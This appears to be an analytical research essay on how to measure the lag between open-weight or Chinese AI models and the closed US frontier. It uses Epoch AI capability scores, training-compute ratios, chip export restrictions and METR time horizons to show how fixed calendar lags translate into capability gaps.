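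Epoch AI deals with this by counting statistical ties as matches. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time since that date.

Epoch AI defines "significantly better" with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. It repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, so that some scores appear twice and others not at all, and fits the ECI again. In each round, it compares the open-weight model's resulting score with the earlier leader's. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the rounds.

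With this rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. Averaging the strict lag over every day covered by the table above gives about seven months, so Epoch AI must have calculated its average somewhat differently. The average capability gap, which needs no rule about ties, was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11.

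The headline figure of four months is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess. The 5 percent threshold favors the follower, because an open-weight model can lose to a closed one in 95 rounds out of 100 and still count as level with it. Sparse data also favors the follower, because it makes it harder to show that one model is better. The rule therefore measures how long closed models have been ahead beyond reasonable doubt. Six months is probably a better central estimate.

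The tie rule also changes the date from which the lag is measured. Suppose Kimi K2.6 tied with every closed model up to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.2. The first closed model to beat Kimi K2.6 would then be GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, and which scores 155.9. The lag on April 20 would have been two and a half months. The blogger yaroslavvb instead measures from the release of the matched closed model, even if no better one comes out for months.

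The lag falls to zero when a rival ties the current leader. In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. This put open models level with closed ones until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The same analysis counted DeepSeek-V2 as a match for GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. If a match required an equal or higher score, then on the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 it would have come about two months later, with Llama 3.1-405B.

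The October analysis found an average lag of 3.5 months and gap of 7 points since January 2023. Epoch AI describes the gap it found in May as slightly larger, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the 90 percent interval around the October lag runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which easily includes four. The October analysis also averaged the horizontal distance across score levels, while the May analysis averaged it across days.

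Epoch AI also revised the scores between October and May. In October, it compared 7 points to the step from o3 to GPT-5. In the May data, that step is less than 3 points because o3's score rose while GPT-5's stayed at 150. Such revisions can change past lags as well as current ones.

### Eight points in five months or eight

The average gap of 8 points is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart (August 7, 2025 and April 23, 2026). This at first seems inconsistent with a lag of four or even six months.

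The frontier's uneven progress explains most of the puzzle. The closed frontier gained only 0.2 points in more than three months after GPT-5 came out. Then Gemini 3 Pro added over 3 points in a day, and later models added almost 6 more by late April. The eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 include the flat period at the start. Kimi K2.6 scored just above the level of that period, so its lag excludes the flat months.

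GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5, at the low end of the flat stretch in frontier scores. On April 23 it was 9.4 points and eight and a half months behind the closed frontier, while Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points and five months behind. The two open-weight models were less than 2 points apart, but their lags differed by more than three months. Had frontier scores been rising faster over that range, the same difference in points might have meant a difference of a few weeks.

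The tie rule accounts for the rest. Epoch AI counts its four months from when closed models became significantly better than the follower, and by then they were already some way above it. The 8-point gap is measured from the follower's own score, so the lag that matches it is the strict figure of six months.

### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far are *backward-looking*, because they count back to the time when the leader stood where the follower stands now. A *forward-looking* lag measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. If φ (phi) is the forward-looking lag at time t, then

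F(t + φ) = L(t).

The backward-looking lag depends on the leader's past scores, which are on record, while the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. In the earlier example with round numbers, the follower was at 112 points, the leader was at 124, and both lags were six months. If the follower speeds up from 2 points a month to 4, it will reach 124 in three months, and if it slows to 1 point a month it will need a year, but the backward-looking lag is six months either way.

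News reports often confuse how long ago the leader was at a rival's current level with how long the rival will take to match the leader. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the first kind of measure, so it does not follow that DeepSeek would match GPT-5.5 eight months later.

The wait is known exactly once the follower has caught up with a particular model. o1-mini came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed it 4.3 months later. The forward-looking lag in September 2024 was therefore 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that before January 2025. On May 28, 2026, the forward-looking lag was the time until an open-weight model would score above 159.4, and nobody could determine it from the data available that day.

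Averaging recent waits underestimates the forward-looking lag if it leaves out gaps that are still open. Suppose the leader reaches a new level every month, and the follower matches half of these levels after three months and the other half after nine. The true average wait is six months. An analyst who looks only at levels the leader reached in the past six months will find that every completed wait lasted three months, because the nine-month waits have not ended yet.

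Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use statistical methods that treat those patients' survival times as minimums. A simpler solution is to record each wait by the date the follower caught up. Every wait in the sample is then complete, and recent figures are comparable with older ones. However, this gives only a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the level the follower has just matched.

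Another weakness of a level-by-level average, even when the analyst dates it this way, is that it stays the same if the follower stops releasing models, because the follower crosses no new levels. A day-by-day lag keeps growing in that case.

Cloutier and colleagues measure how long rivals take to overtake selected landmark models. They treat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as the start of the current era of AI agents, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it on their tests after 4.8 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open-weight models took six months to beat GPT-5.2, and the first to do so was GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because they consider it more reliable in practice, which is a fair reason, but the six-month figure is more useful to readers who care about the highest score.

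### Announcement, release or download

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. Epoch AI's data lists both dates. The first open-weight model to score higher was Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. Open models therefore took 9.4 months to catch up counting from o3's release, or 13.2 months counting from its announcement.

The release date is the better choice for most purposes. Outsiders could not use o3 or test it properly in December, and the model a company demonstrates sometimes differs slightly from the one it later sells. But to measure when OpenAI had the ability, the count should start no later than December.

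Open-weight models can have another delay, between the day a developer starts selling access and the day it posts the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights for July 27. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* discussed it as an open model immediately, on the stated assumption that the company would keep its promise. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that it did. By the definition used here, K3 was a closed model for those eleven days, so it raised the Chinese frontier on July 16 but did not raise the open-weight frontier until July 27.

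The same thing happened in the fall, when Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model on October 27 and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were out. A difference of a week or two barely changes an average of several months, though it may matter to network defenders. But a developer can decide not to release the weights after all, so an analyst who counts promised weights should be ready to remove the model.

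Developers finish training a model some time before they release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, the wait until it released Fable 5 was 114 days. Such delays affect the lag only if the leader and the follower wait for different lengths of time:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

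If the leader waits four months to release a finished model and the follower waits one, a lag of four months between releases means a lag of seven months between finished models. Cloutier and colleagues raise longer safety testing at the American companies as a possible objection to their own results. They reply that long delays are nothing new, as GPT-4 shows. That is a good defense of a trend over time, since a constant delay would not create one, but the lag between releases can still differ from the lag between finished models.

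### Lucky scores and missing models

A frontier consists of the highest scores, which are more likely than others to be inflated by luck. Suppose that five closed models and one open-weight model are equally good, and that random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the five closed scores will on average be 2.3 points too high, while the open model's score will on average be right, so the chart will show closed models ahead even though they are no better. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained about one point a month. At that pace, the open developer would appear to need more than two months to catch up.

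A lucky score inflates the running best until a later model beats it or the tester revises it. Luck can also help the follower, by ending a lag too early. But testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so on balance luck probably makes the closed frontier look too high. Counting ties as matches gives some protection against this, which is the best argument for Epoch AI's lenient rule.

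Missing scores can make the measured lag too long or too short. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, but the data behind the May analysis has no ECI score for it, so Kimi K2.6 remained the best scored open-weight model until the end of the period. If V4 Pro would have scored higher than Kimi K2.6, the measured lag for those last five weeks is too long.

Epoch AI had warned of the same problem in October 2025, when it had too few results for two recent open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. It expected both to beat DeepSeek's best score, but gpt-oss-120b later scored 140.8, below the 142.2 of DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1. However, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scores 145.8 in the newer data, so the open-weight frontier was higher than it had appeared in October.

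Epoch AI points out that the leading closed-model companies do not always release their most capable models. This would make the true lag longer than four months, as would the weaker results of open-weight models on private benchmarks.

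## Gaps in training compute and effective compute

A calendar lag relies on test scores, so it covers only released and tested models. Analysts can also compare models by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, without testing the model.

Training compute counts operations, so it doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the operations has in effect doubled its compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the methods.

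A ratio of effective compute converts into months if the leader's growth rate is known. Suppose the leader has R times as much as the follower, and its own amount grows by a factor of g each year. The leader had the follower's present amount τ years ago, where g^τ = R. Taking logarithms and counting in months gives

lag in months = 12 × log R / log g.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. If methods did not improve, a tenfold gap would correspond to a lead of 17 months. If methods improve 2.1-fold a year, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year and the same gap corresponds to 12 months. If they improve fivefold a year, effective compute grows 25-fold and the gap corresponds to less than nine months.

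| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 10.5× a year | Growth of 25× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.2 months | 3.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 10× | 17.2 months | 11.8 months | 8.6 months |
| 25× | 24.0 months | 16.4 months | 12.0 months |
| 100× | 34.3 months | 23.5 months | 17.2 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag because the leader passed the follower's position more recently. In the earlier example, the developer that trailed by a factor of two in effective compute is about three months behind.

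### How fast methods improve

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that training methods became 2.83 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. Two later papers give conflicting evidence.

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues used capability scores to estimate that Meta's first Llama models gained 0.18 units of capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. With compute held fixed, capability rose by 0.30 units a year. Achieving that gain through extra compute alone would have taken e^(0.30/0.18), or about five, times as many operations, so they estimated that methods improved about fivefold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 10. Llama 2 gives an estimate of fourfold, with an interval of 1 (no progress) to 10. When they tracked the best methods instead of the most capable models, their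 estimates were fourfold and eightfold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed algorithmic improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7.

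The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs also grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that early Transformers had an advantage of about 350-fold. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, but a developer whose training runs stayed at 10^16 operations, a tiny amount of compute, would have gained only about 20-fold.

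If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single efficiency multiplier is misleading. Suppose that the leader and the follower both train mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, and that the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that such models gain 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs because they keep getting bigger, but gain nothing relative to ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage stays at twofold. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate used in that calculation, the follower is 20 months behind. An analyst who added the 63 percent regardless of scale would get 14 or 15 months, which is too short because the follower doesn't receive that gain until it has more compute. The ratio and the growth rate have to use the same reference method. Measured against LSTMs,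 the follower's shortfall is about 22-fold, not tenfold, and at the faster growth rate that is again a lag of 20 months.

The evidence for this is still thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and the extrapolation depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check whether gains depend on scale, so they assumed that they do not. The experiments also cover innovations only up to 2023 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth a tenfold increase in compute, which may partly explain why the estimates based on capability scores are higher.

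Anyone converting compute into months should therefore give a range. A tenfold gap equals 20 months at the low ends of the intervals (compute growing fourfold a year, with no gain in efficiency) and seven months at the high ends (compute growing sixfold a year and efficiency tenfold).

### Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4

Grok 4, which the American company xAI released on July 9, 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It scores 147.4 on the ECI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 86 times fewer than Grok 4's. The 90 percent ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so it is safer to treat the models as equal than to rank Kimi higher.

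At fivefold growth a year, an 86-fold shortfall in compute is worth 33 months. Moonshot AI needed six and a half.

Better methods can't explain all of this, because they would have had to improve about 3,000-fold a year. At four- to eightfold a year, they account for a factor of two or three between July and January, which leaves a factor of at least 27 unexplained.

Grok 4 probably accounts for much of the rest. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4, and it scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as many, so either xAI used its compute inefficiently or the estimate for Grok 4 is too high. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both American models "speculative" and its estimate for Kimi K2.5 only "likely". Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, used 11 times less compute, and scored about two points lower. Normal progress in methods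 explains a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of four to six unexplained.

Distillation may explain some of the remainder, because the student model's count leaves out the operations used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their own efficiency estimates. But better training data or errors in the estimates could also produce a factor of four, and Epoch AI's table does not separate these causes.

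Models trained with equal compute can differ considerably in capability too. Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were each trained with just under 5 × 10^24 operations and came out 11 days apart. Qwen3 scores 145.8 on the ECI and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, though their ranges overlap. The ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the five-point gap is about four months of progress. OpenAI's open model scored lower even though the company had stronger models to learn from.

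If effective compute is defined by capability, Kimi K2.5 has as much of it as Grok 4, because the two are equally capable. This definition is consistent, but it derives effective compute from test scores and so adds no information beyond them.

### Training runs, chips and customers

The compute used to train a model shows what its developer has already done. The developer's next model depends on its total stock of chips, owned or rented, which it must divide among training, experiments and serving customers. A developer can therefore have enough chips for one large training run but too few to also run experiments and serve customers.

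Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and they expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. But chip production is a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can use, because Chinese companies have also trained on Nvidia chips and each American developer gets only part of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving models. The five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half.

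The compute shortage has affected Chinese developers most visibly in serving customers. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Z.ai had cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level and raised its prices, and that ByteDance had imposed quotas on its cloud services. DeepSeek's service went down for nearly 12 hours in late March. Turning customers away also leaves a company with less revenue to buy more chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

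A developer's total stock of compute matters more for future leads than the size of its last training run, and the part left over for experiments probably matters most. If some methods show their value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a developer with few spare chips will have trouble finding them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of the capacity that five top developers actually use, which are more relevant here than national chip totals.

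The growth rate in the formula may not last either. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, while the computing power of new AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold. Developers have been putting more chips into each run and training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach nine months, about the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. If developers stopped lengthening their runs and changed nothing else, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. A tenfold gap in training compute would then equal 22 months rather than 17.

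### Cheaper models and home computers

Falling costs somewhat help a follower that is short of chips. Stewart reports that Epoch AI's David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by 47 percent a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. They found no other transformative technology that became cheaper as fast; the cost of DNA sequencing took four times as long to fall by the same amount.

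The formula for months also applies to the cost of using a model. If the trend continues, a customer who can spend only a tenth of what today's best performance costs will be able to afford it in about 11 months. This trend is only weak evidence about the cost of training a model, however. A price cut also helps the leader, who can serve more customers or run more experiments with the same chips.

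In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That is a calendar lag in which the follower is anyone who owns a good gaming computer. This lag matters for misuse because export rules for data centers can hardly stop somebody from running a downloaded model at home.

The finding is more than a year old, and work has since shifted toward agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Caixin Global quotes Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, saying that agents need tens or hundreds of times more text per task. A model running on a home computer might match an old frontier model's answers and still be too slow for agent tasks.

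### The nine-month projection

In November 2026, the US government restricted Chinese developers' use of American chips through computing power rented in other countries. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), anyone supplying US chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if the center offers companies from China or other embargoed countries more than the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data center, has 2,000 times that much computing power.

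An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40 percent of this. On those assumptions, 750 chips would take about seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's and about seven years to complete one the size of GPT-5's. A company could try to spread a run over several sites, though that is technically harder.

News reports soon linked such restrictions to a lag of nine months, the figure in the headline of Ahmed's article. The figure seems to come from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes the estimate, which DeepSeek researchers made in internal discussions in October: the gap could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became completely impossible. The condition did not involve chips, and the Commerce Department announced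 its rule only later, on November 16. The nine-month figure is therefore an informed guess about distillation, and nobody seems to have calculated it from a loss of compute.

The reports that convert compute into time do so through release dates. KIberblick, citing unnamed insiders, writes that Z.ai had planned GLM-5.5 for November and that the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot AI lost all its foreign compute, the wait between its top models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027. Moonshot AI is especially exposed because, Parekh reports, the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power came from data centers outside China. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba, which are larger, have also warned of delays.

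If Moonshot AI releases a model every six months, and each comes out four months behind the frontier, its lag moves between four and ten months and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, the lag moves between four and sixteen months and averages ten, so the six-month delay adds three months to the average. This assumes that the later model improves enough to make up for the longer wait. If a year's work brings only the improvement that six months used to bring, Moonshot AI falls a further six months behind every year. The lag for China as a whole would grow less if another Chinese developer kept up its pace.

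The compute formula gives a lag longer than nine months. If American training runs were 25 times as large as Chinese ones, matching the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, the lag would be 12 to 16 months at the two growth rates used above for effective compute. But the gap may already have been about that large in January 2026. If American training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after GPT-5, the leader's largest run would by then have been about 24 times the size of Kimi K2.5's. The formula would again have given a lag of 12 to 16 months, but the lag measured on the ECI at the time was less than six months.

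So Chinese developers have done at least twice as well as their compute would suggest, with some help from distillation. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI distill from GPT-6 Astra. A lag of nine months is a believable estimate for a world without distillation, because it falls between the measured lag and the one calculated from compute. If Chinese developers lost both distillation and foreign chips, a lag of a year or more would not be surprising. But they would still have the Nvidia chips already in China, and existing data centers have 90 days to get a license, so much of the effect would come only after mid-February 2027.

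All these projections take American progress as given. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They separate what China could achieve with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. Two followers with the same nine-month lag could progress at quite different rates during an American pause, depending on how much of their progress is their own.

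## How faster progress widens the gap behind a fixed lag

A follower with a six-month lag is behind by whatever the leader achieved in the past six months. If the leader speeds up and the lag stays the same, the follower falls further behind in capability.

This follows from the definitions of the capability gap G and the calendar lag τ. The follower's level F(t) equals the leader's earlier level L(t − τ), so

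G(t) = L(t) − L(t − τ) = ∫ L′(s) ds, with s running from t − τ to t.

Here L′(s) is the leader's rate of progress at time s, and the integral adds up its progress over the whole lag. If the leader's average rate over that period is v, then

G = v × τ.

The length of a queue works the same way. If two people join every minute and each waits ten minutes, 20 people are standing in line.

When a leader doubles its pace, a follower that stays the same number of months behind ends up with twice the capability gap. If the gap stays the same instead, the lag halves, so a shorter lag doesn't prove that the follower is catching up in capability.

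Two Chinese models illustrate this, using ECI scores that Epoch AI retrieved in September 2026. DeepSeek-V2 had a lag of almost 14 months when it came out in May 2024, but the best American model was only 3 points ahead. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. American models had passed that score just 4.4 months earlier, yet the best of them, Claude Fable 5, was 5 points ahead. The lag was two-thirds shorter and the gap was larger, because the frontier had risen at about 2.6 points a year during DeepSeek-V2's lag and at 14 points a year during Kimi K3's. (The 3-point gap is a rough figure, since the 90 percent range for DeepSeek-V2 alone is 8 points wide.)

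### How much the frontier has sped up

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag, Epoch AI's estimate for China, amounts to a gap of 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one. An 8-point gap is a lag of 16 months at the slower pace and seven at the faster one.

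A follower with a fixed lag must match each of the leader's accelerations later, so the gap widens gradually when the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader suddenly goes from 6 points a year to 14, and the follower stays seven months behind. For the next seven months the follower still advances at the old rate, so the gap grows by two-thirds of a point each month. Then the follower speeds up too, and the gap settles at about 8 points.

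Epoch AI got its two rates by fitting one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, ending with Claude Fable 5. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other. Part of the acceleration was therefore a one-time jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

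In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI tried to date the change. It used 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted two lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, and chose the one with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

These estimates are very uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90 percent interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint and from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speedup. If the lag stayed fixed, the gap grew by between 30 percent and about 200 percent. A line with a breakpoint outperformed a single straight line in only 80 to 90 percent of the resamples, depending on the criterion.

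The whole interval for the breakpoint lies before September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out, although Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models. This is probably because the fit requires the two lines to meet. It can't include a sudden jump, so it has to start bending earlier to reach the higher scores in time. Extended backward, the reasoning line from the newer analysis would cross the non-reasoning line in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

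Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to older data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted newer results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact form of growth.

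WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. The capability gap behind a fixed lag may have widened a lot in coding but very little in work that is harder to check.

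Progress may have accelerated a second time since then. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on confidential data from the company. The main result, as Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on an internal version of the ECI from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the twelve months before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speedup at roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the whole frontier went from 14 points a year to 28, a six-month lag would be worth 14 points instead of 7.

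The public ECI data does not show this doubling. Its record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 fit one straight line quite well, and in mid-August Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5, about 2 points below the line. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The speedup appears when Anthropic's internal models are included, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For released models, 14 points a year is still the better-supported figure, though the data behind it ends before the large fall releases.

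### Lags measured in time horizons

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

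Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so it is natural to express the gap as a ratio. If the horizon doubles every D months, then

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(τ/D).

A six-month lag is a factor of 1.8 if horizons double every seven months and 2.8 if they double every four.

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A few months later, *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training that drove it took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

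The most recent figure, a doubling every four months, comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That figure describes METR's original chart, but according to the article, some capabilities were still growing exponentially in a November update.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Lag behind a leader with a threefold advantage |
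|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (ryan_greenblatt) | 210 days | 1.8× | 10.9 months |
| 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | 185 days | 2.0× | 9.6 months |
| 2025, to August (ryan_greenblatt) | 135 days | 2.6× | 7.0 months |
| Early 2026 (*METR Time Horizons*) | 110 days | 3.2× | 5.7 months |
| November 2026 (Newsroom America) | 4 months | 2.8× | 6.3 months |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it is often an average of a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. For a doubling time of four months, a change of that size would put the ratio between the leader's and follower's time horizons at 2.6 to 3.2 for a six-month lag. The doubling time could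 still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

The horizons are much less certain. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affected every model equally would not change the ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's, or the lag. But the newest models have a further problem that does not cancel out.

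### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model with a time horizon of 15 hours and one with a horizon of 50 hours could both solve nearly all of them, so their results would look much the same. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the top of that interval is more than 14 months of progress above the bottom. It is therefore hard to tell a three-month lag from a nine-month one using such a score.

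Adding longer tasks helps, but METR can afford to have people attempt only a limited number of them. Cotra notes that the set contains few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure." The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America describes two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments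 and did worse than people.

Open-ended tasks make it harder to define a single gap. A leader may be several doublings ahead on software tasks that a program can check, while neither it nor the follower can do an open-ended task such as designing a useful evaluation. Measured acceleration is also strongest where progress is easiest to measure, so applying a four-month doubling time to research judgment would be a guess.

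### Three growth paths with the same lag

Whether the gap behind a fixed lag τ grows over time depends on the shape of the leader's curve. If the curve is a straight line, L(t) = a + bt, the gap stays at bτ. If it is exponential, L(t) = A × 2^(t/D), the ratio between leader and follower stays at 2^(τ/D), while the difference grows in proportion to the leader's level.

On a hyperbolic curve, growth accelerates so sharply that the formula reaches infinity on a finite date T:

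L(t) = C / (T − t).

The follower's level is C / (T − t + τ), so the ratio is

L(t) / F(t) = 1 + τ / (T − t).

With a six-month lag, the leader's level is 1.5 times the follower's a year before the limit date and 7 times the follower's a month before it.

The table compares the three paths, with the follower exactly six months behind on each. Twelve months before the hyperbola's limit date, the leader is at 100 and the follower at 67 on all three. Each cell gives the difference between leader and follower, with the ratio in brackets.

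| Months before the limit date | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33 (1.5×) | 33 (1.5×) | 33 (1.5×) |
| 6 | 33 (1.3×) | 50 (1.5×) | 100 (2×) |
| 3 | 33 (1.3×) | 61 (1.5×) | 267 (3×) |
| 1 | 33 (1.3×) | 70 (1.5×) | 1,029 (7×) |

The three cases in the top row have the same lag, difference and ratio, so nobody could tell from that day's comparison which path the developers were on. Eleven months later, the difference is 33 points in one case and over 1,000 in another. Forecasters also need the leader's history, and even that may not be enough.

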